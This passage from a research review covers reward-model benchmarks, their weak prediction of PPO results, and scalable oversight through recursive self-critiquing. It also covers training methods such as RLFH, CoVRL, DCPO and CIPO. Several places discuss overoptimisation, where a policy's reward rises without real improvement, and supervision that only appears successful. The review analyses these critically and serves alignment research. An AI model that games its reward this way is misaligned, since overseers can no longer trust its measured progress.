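The top row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine solutions 407, so a reward model's score could depend more on whether it favors shorter or longer solutions than on how well it judges mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions removed much of the difference in length.

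Like the 2024 experiment, these results show that the choice of responses matters a great deal. Wen and colleagues had found no consistent benefit in taking test responses from the policy being trained, and Kim and colleagues got their best results by mixing responses from many models. But the newer results suggest that a good design can predict much better than the 2024 experiment did. Kim and colleagues' best designs reached an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while the Pearson correlation of 0.640 in the 2024 experiment corresponds to an r² of 0.41. Mathematics may be easier to predict, because an answer is either right or wrong. The top design's rank will also be partly due to luck, because it was the best of 16 designs compared on only 14 reward models.

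Kim and colleagues also found that the designs most closely correlated with overoptimisation were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for overoptimisation but only 0.74 for PPO. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks, and advise developers to use overoptimisation as a check rather than as the goal.

### A good score and a poor policy

The largest test of this kind is *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor to RewardBench from the same group. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them previously unreleased and taken from people's real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. One section instead uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks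 that the reward model does not strongly favour one right answer over another. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses, the benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven other tests. This is higher than the 0.752 found in the 2024 experiment and supports the view that accuracy is a useful guide for best-of-n. However, the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy. The correlation might be lower for stronger policies, which answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made less difference.

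The results with PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tests they used to evaluate the results.

| Reward model built from | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-16 | Result with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
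| Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The two result columns average different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable. The highest-scoring reward model was the best of the 17 for best-of-16 but almost useless for PPO. The researchers attribute this to the reward model and the policy having been trained differently after starting from the same base model. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also did worse. Among the nine reasonably good models with neither mismatch, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7.

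The paper gives no correlation for PPO, but its published scores for the 17 models yield a Pearson coefficient of about 0.72 and a Spearman coefficient of about −0.04. The Pearson figure depends almost entirely on one reward model that the researchers had trained on reversed preferences. Without it, the coefficient falls to about 0.2. Accuracy was enough to identify a broken reward model here, but it ranked the 17 models no better than chance.

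This is another reason to doubt the 2024 figure for PPO, a Spearman correlation of 0.610. The researchers used identical prompts and built the policy and all ten reward models from Llama 3, so neither kind of mismatch could occur.

### Which errors matter

In February 2026, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still called the relation between reward model accuracy and policy performance "poorly understood", citing the ICLR paper as evidence. New benchmarks have not resolved this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicted downstream performance better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, but its Spearman correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

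Shang and colleagues offer an explanation for such low figures: accuracy treats every error as harmful, but some errors make no difference and some even help. They analysed a simplified form of policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In the simplest case, training raises a response's underlying score in the policy at a rate of

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

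Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8. The mediocre response's probability then rises at a rate of 0.16 and the best one's at only 0.018, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one. An imperfect proxy can thus train a policy faster than the true reward. In the 2024 experiment's terms, NDR could exceed 1 after a limited amount of training, so the golden-trained policy is not always an upper limit.

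Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a more forgiving measure. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average, because training will not make those responses more likely. The new measure usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* appears to have the strongest result from 2026. It studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two such models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed even though its reward continued to rise. The researchers found that the second model more often chose the right response for a bad reason, such as praising its bulleted list when it was really better because it showed sympathy for an upset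 user. On one benchmark, the second model gave bad reasons for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the first.

They therefore count a choice as correct only if the reason is also sound. On the same benchmark, HelpSteer3, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.947, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy. Training a reward model on the right choices alone raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of its correct choices that had bad reasons from 40 to 47 per cent. Li, Wen and colleagues made a similar diagnosis of their reward models, which gave right answers on familiar data for reasons that failed elsewhere.

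The 0.947 figure partly measures agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and also decided whether each reward model's reasons matched them. The method also requires written reasons, so it can't be used on the reward models in the 2024 experiment, which, like most of those on RewardBench at the time, produced only a number.

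## Training signals beyond direct human preference

A preference label helps only if the person who gives it can tell which response is better. The filter that made GPT-4o's labels usable in CheemsPreference came from human judgements, but people can't judge a proof they can't follow or the answers of a model that knows more than they do. Researchers call the problem of supervising such a model scalable oversight. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that people judge critiques of the answers, or critiques of those critiques.

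Wen is the first of the paper's eight authors and one of four who contributed equally. According to a footnote, the idea came mainly from a discussion between Jie Lou and Xing Yu of Xiaohongshu, where Wen was then an intern.

### Two hypotheses and a protocol

RLHF relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Writing a critique is also a kind of production, so the first hypothesis is that judging a critique is easier than writing one. The second is that this repeats, so that each further level is easier than the one before. In a long proof, for example, the first critics have to find the doubtful step, while the next judge can start from the steps they picked out. (A judge who looks only at those steps will of course miss any error that both critics overlooked.)

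At the bottom level, two people or models answer the same question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both responses, assesses them, and gives an answer to the original question, which need not match either response. At the next level, called critique of critique, a judge reads the question, the two responses and two such critiques, and again gives an assessment and an answer. A third-level judge also reads two critiques of critiques. Accuracy at every level is the share of final answers that are correct, and does not measure the quality of the critiques themselves.

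Higher levels of critique take more effort, which alone could raise accuracy. The researchers therefore compare each level with a majority vote that takes about the same effort, counting every response or critique as one unit. A critique of critique takes five units: two responses, two critiques and the final judgement. They compare it with the most common answer among five independent responses, and with the most common answer among two responses and three critiques of them. A third-level critique takes seven units.

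A second baseline, naive voting, counts the answers that a judge has already seen. It is a weak test at the first level because a vote between two responses, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate on average than a single response.

### What the human study found

The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five tasks. The tasks were English reading from a Chinese university test (CET-6), mathematics and Chinese reading from or modelled on the college entrance exam (Gaokao), and verbal and visual reasoning from the civil service exam. Participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each level.

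| Task | Response | Critique | Critique of critique | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| CET-6 English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level in all five tasks, and so did the annotators' confidence, except for a tie between the two critique levels on the civil service exam. The time for the last step usually fell, as in Gaokao Chinese, where it went from 17.8 minutes for a response to 10.3 minutes for a critique of critique. When the researchers tried a third level on two tasks, accuracy rose again, to 93.8 per cent in mathematics and 67.2 per cent in English.

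Most of the increase disappears when compared with the equal-effort vote. Critique of critique beats that vote by 4.0 points in mathematics, between one and two points in visual reasoning and the civil service exam, and 0.16 points in English, and ties with it in Chinese. The third level of critique beats the vote by 2.6 points in mathematics and 3.9 in English.

With 64 questions, each is worth 1.6 points, so the third-level gain in mathematics, from 90.6 to 93.8 per cent, amounts to two questions. A 95 per cent confidence interval around 90.6 runs from roughly 81 to 96. All the methods were tested on the same questions, so the differences between them are somewhat more certain than that interval suggests, and the recursive method did no worse in any of the seven comparisons. This is modest evidence that the structure helps, much weaker than the rise from 66.3 to 93.8 per cent suggests.

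It is also unclear whether the critiques caused the improvement. The second-level judge can read four earlier analyses, while in a majority vote nobody reads the other answers. A better control would give one person four independent responses and ask for a final answer. If that person did as well as the second-level judge, the benefit would come from reading several attempts, and the result would not support the hypothesis that critiques are easier to judge.

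### People supervising a stronger model

The study most directly relevant to oversight used the hardest Gaokao mathematics questions and a reading test for English majors, TEM4. The models answered these questions better than the annotators did. Qwen2.5 models of two sizes wrote the responses and the lower-level critiques, and people made only the final judgement. The researchers left out questions that a model always or never got right.

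| Questions and model | People alone | Judging responses | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| TEM4, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| TEM4, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Wen and colleagues compare each human accuracy figure with the accuracy of the AI outputs one level down. People were more accurate in ten of twelve cases, and their average advantage across all twelve was 4.2 points. This is encouraging because the same people had done worse than the model when they answered alone. In the other two cases, accepting the model's previous output would have been better than asking a person.

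The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker. Accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four conditions, and in the fourth it fell at the second level before recovering. These drops are as small as the gains in the first study and may also be noise, but the pattern does not support the claim that judging keeps getting easier.

The table for this study also doesn't include a simple vote over several AI responses at equal effort, which might have done as well. Annotators can raise their accuracy by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest. This would look like successful supervision in the results, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the annotator knew.

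### Models judging themselves

When models filled every role, critiques at all levels mostly failed to improve on the models' first responses. The researchers then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts, but in fewer than 70 per cent of them. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B rose from 31.7 per cent to 34.6, 35.2 and 35.9 after the first, second and third levels of critique. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose questions with low scores at the response stage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same model gained 14 points from the first critique and no more from the higher levels.

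In another test, Qwen2.5 14B gave the correct answer 55.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two responses was right, but 1.1 per cent of the time when both were wrong. It mostly accepted whatever the responses agreed on, and the higher levels were no better at telling right inputs from wrong ones.

These are small models from 2024, so the failure is weak evidence about current ones. No replication of the recursive protocol with stronger models has surfaced. The nearest evidence concerns debate, an older proposal in which two models defend opposing answers before a judge. In the recursive method, by contrast, the critics have no side to defend, and the judge can reject both critiques or accept an answer they share. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested recent pairs such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash as judge. They found that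 debate helped on code and logic only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. If the same holds for critiques, Qwen2.5 14B may have been too weak.

### Training a critic, and rewarding single facts

*Critic-CoT* (2025), with Xin Zheng as first author and Wen as fourth of ten, addresses weak critics by training a model to check a solution step by step instead of judging it as a whole. The researchers construct the training examples automatically, without human annotation. The trained model can discard solutions in which it finds an error, or revise them until it finds none. Both uses improved results on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, and learning to critique also made the model better at solving problems.

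*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which lists Wen first among eleven authors, presents a method for reducing false statements called Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). It addresses a limitation of ordinary reward models, which give one score to a whole response. If a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes, a single low score would discourage the true claim along with the false one.

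RLFH has the policy split its own response into separate facts and check each against an external source of knowledge. The policy rates how informative each fact is as well as whether it is true, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing. These ratings become rewards for the individual tokens that express each fact. In a biography of Marie Curie, for example, the words claiming she won three Nobel Prizes would lower the reward, while the words saying she was born in Warsaw would raise it. The policy learns from responses it has just written, so the feedback addresses its current mistakes. The researchers report fewer false statements on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and SQuADv2, and on a biography-writing test.

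The external source matters because a model that checked facts against its own memory would mark as true any falsehood it had learned. But the policy is still the judge, and it changes during training. If its judgments became more lenient, the reward could rise without any gain in truthfulness, which would be another form of overoptimisation.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

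The three RLVR papers with Wen as an author all build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of responses, and GRPO gives each of them an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two responses out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the policy's weights much as PPO does. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the question.

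RLVR works well in mathematics and programming, but few other subjects have a reliable checker. In chemistry, for example, two people can write the same reaction in formats that a simple program will not recognise as equivalent. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou et al., 2026) replaces the checker with the policy's own probabilities. In its method, CoVRL, the policy writes some reasoning and is rewarded with the log-probability it then assigns to the reference answer, because good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and then in the ICML 2026 proceedings, with Wen as first of nine authors.

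Earlier methods used this reward too, but they gave the policy only the question to reason from. The policy rarely produced anything useful on hard questions, and sound reasoning could receive a low reward because it led to a differently worded answer. CoVRL therefore alternates at random between sampling reasoning from the question alone, as the policy will do in use, and giving the policy the reference answer first so that it writes reasoning that leads to that answer.

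The danger is that the policy learns to justify answers it could never have found. To prevent this, CoVRL trains a mixture of the two modes, in which the probability of each token is the average of its probabilities with and without the answer. The objective is

average log-probability of the reference answer − KL divergence of the mixture from question-only reasoning

so reasoning that depends too heavily on having seen the answer costs reward. The samples come from one mode or the other and not from the mixture itself, so the method reweights them. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 without the answer and 0.5 with it. The mixture gives it 0.3. If the token came from the answer-guided mode, its initial weight is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and if it came from the question-only mode, its weight is 3. A step that the policy found unaided thus counts for more.

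Wen and colleagues report that CoVRL improves performance by 12.4 per cent over the untrained model and by 2.3 per cent over the strongest earlier method that needs no checker, so most of the benefit comes from the general approach rather than the coupling. CoVRL removes the need for a program that compares answers, which is useful in chemistry. But it still needs a reference answer for every training question, so it doesn't help with questions that have no known answer.

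### Accuracy and confidence

A reward of 1 or 0 gives a policy no incentive to express uncertainty. Ma and colleagues, with Wen second of nine authors, measured the effect on Qwen3-8B. During ordinary GRPO training, the model's average confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although many of its answers were still wrong.

They trace the difficulty to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its confidence is still somewhat higher on correct responses than on wrong ones. Making the correct responses more probable then raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. When a single update pursues both goals, their effects partly cancel. This explanation fits the results of earlier methods, which improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

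The paper's other theoretical claim is too strong. The claim is that without a term to encourage variety, any optimal policy must put all its probability on one correct response. But a policy that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. RLVR permits collapse onto one response, but the proof does not show that RLVR requires it.

The remedy, DCPO, has the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the usual reward for correctness, while the confidence tokens receive a separate reward that falls as the stated confidence moves away from a target. The target combines the correctness of that answer with the share of correct answers in its group. If two answers in eight are correct and the two components are weighted equally, the target is 0.625 for a correct answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. Including the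 group's share makes the signal steadier, and including the individual result trains the model to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

| Qwen3-8B, average of five mathematics tests | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated confidence | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
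| RLCR, an earlier method with one combined reward | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate training of the two parts | 57.3 | 0.258 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. DCPO barely improves on RLCR's calibration, but it avoids the loss of accuracy. The last row suggests that this is because it separates the rewards.

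The evidence that RLVR worsens overconfidence depends on the measure of confidence. Ma and colleagues also report an error that counts only overconfidence. Under GRPO, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they used token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when they used the model's stated confidence. The second comparison is more relevant to DCPO, which trains stated confidence. By that measure, the model was badly overconfident both before and after GRPO, so GRPO did not cause the problem.

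### Learning from failed attempts

GRPO also treats every wrong answer to a question alike, whether the policy misunderstood the problem or made an arithmetic error in the last line. Ren and colleagues, with Wen fourth of nine authors, try to distinguish between such failures with CIPO. They give the policy the question and its own failed attempt, ask for a new solution, and check it automatically. A near miss will lead to a correct solution more often than a hopeless attempt will, so the corrections carry information that the original reward of 0 did not. The policy trains on these corrections and ordinary responses together.

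A policy shown only failed attempts might learn to change every attempt. CIPO therefore includes some correct attempts, increases their proportion if the policy starts making them worse, and gives an extra penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one. It also favours questions of medium difficulty, where responses are most likely to differ in reward.

On six mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.8 per cent before training, 59.8 after GRPO and 64.4 after CIPO. The 4.55-point gain over GRPO overstates CIPO's advantage, because CIPO samples corrections in addition to the usual responses. When GRPO drew sixteen responses per question, about the same total, it averaged 61.1, which reduced the gap to 3.3 points. PRIME, a rival method that also rewards intermediate steps, averaged 62.9, but its training was unstable and the researchers used its best checkpoint.

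Ren and colleagues also argue that CIPO enables the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes. They gave the trained models 32 attempts at each problem in three competition sets and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. CIPO averaged 85.6 per cent and the standard GRPO run averaged 78.3. However, three GRPO runs with different sampling settings ranged from 71.9 to 79.4, a spread as large as CIPO's lead, and two of the sets have only 30 problems each.

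The gain in correction is clearer. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests criticism and correction separately, the model's success at correcting solutions rose from 67.6 per cent to 70.7 with GRPO and 75.4 with CIPO. Its success at judging whether a solution was right was almost the same with either method, at 93.9 per cent with GRPO and 94.0 with CIPO. The starting model had already reached 92.8, which left little room for improvement. Unfamiliar kinds of problem left more room, but CIPO's average lead in judging them was also only 0.4 points. Practice at correcting answers did not make the model noticeably better at criticism, the skill that recursive self-critiquing would need.
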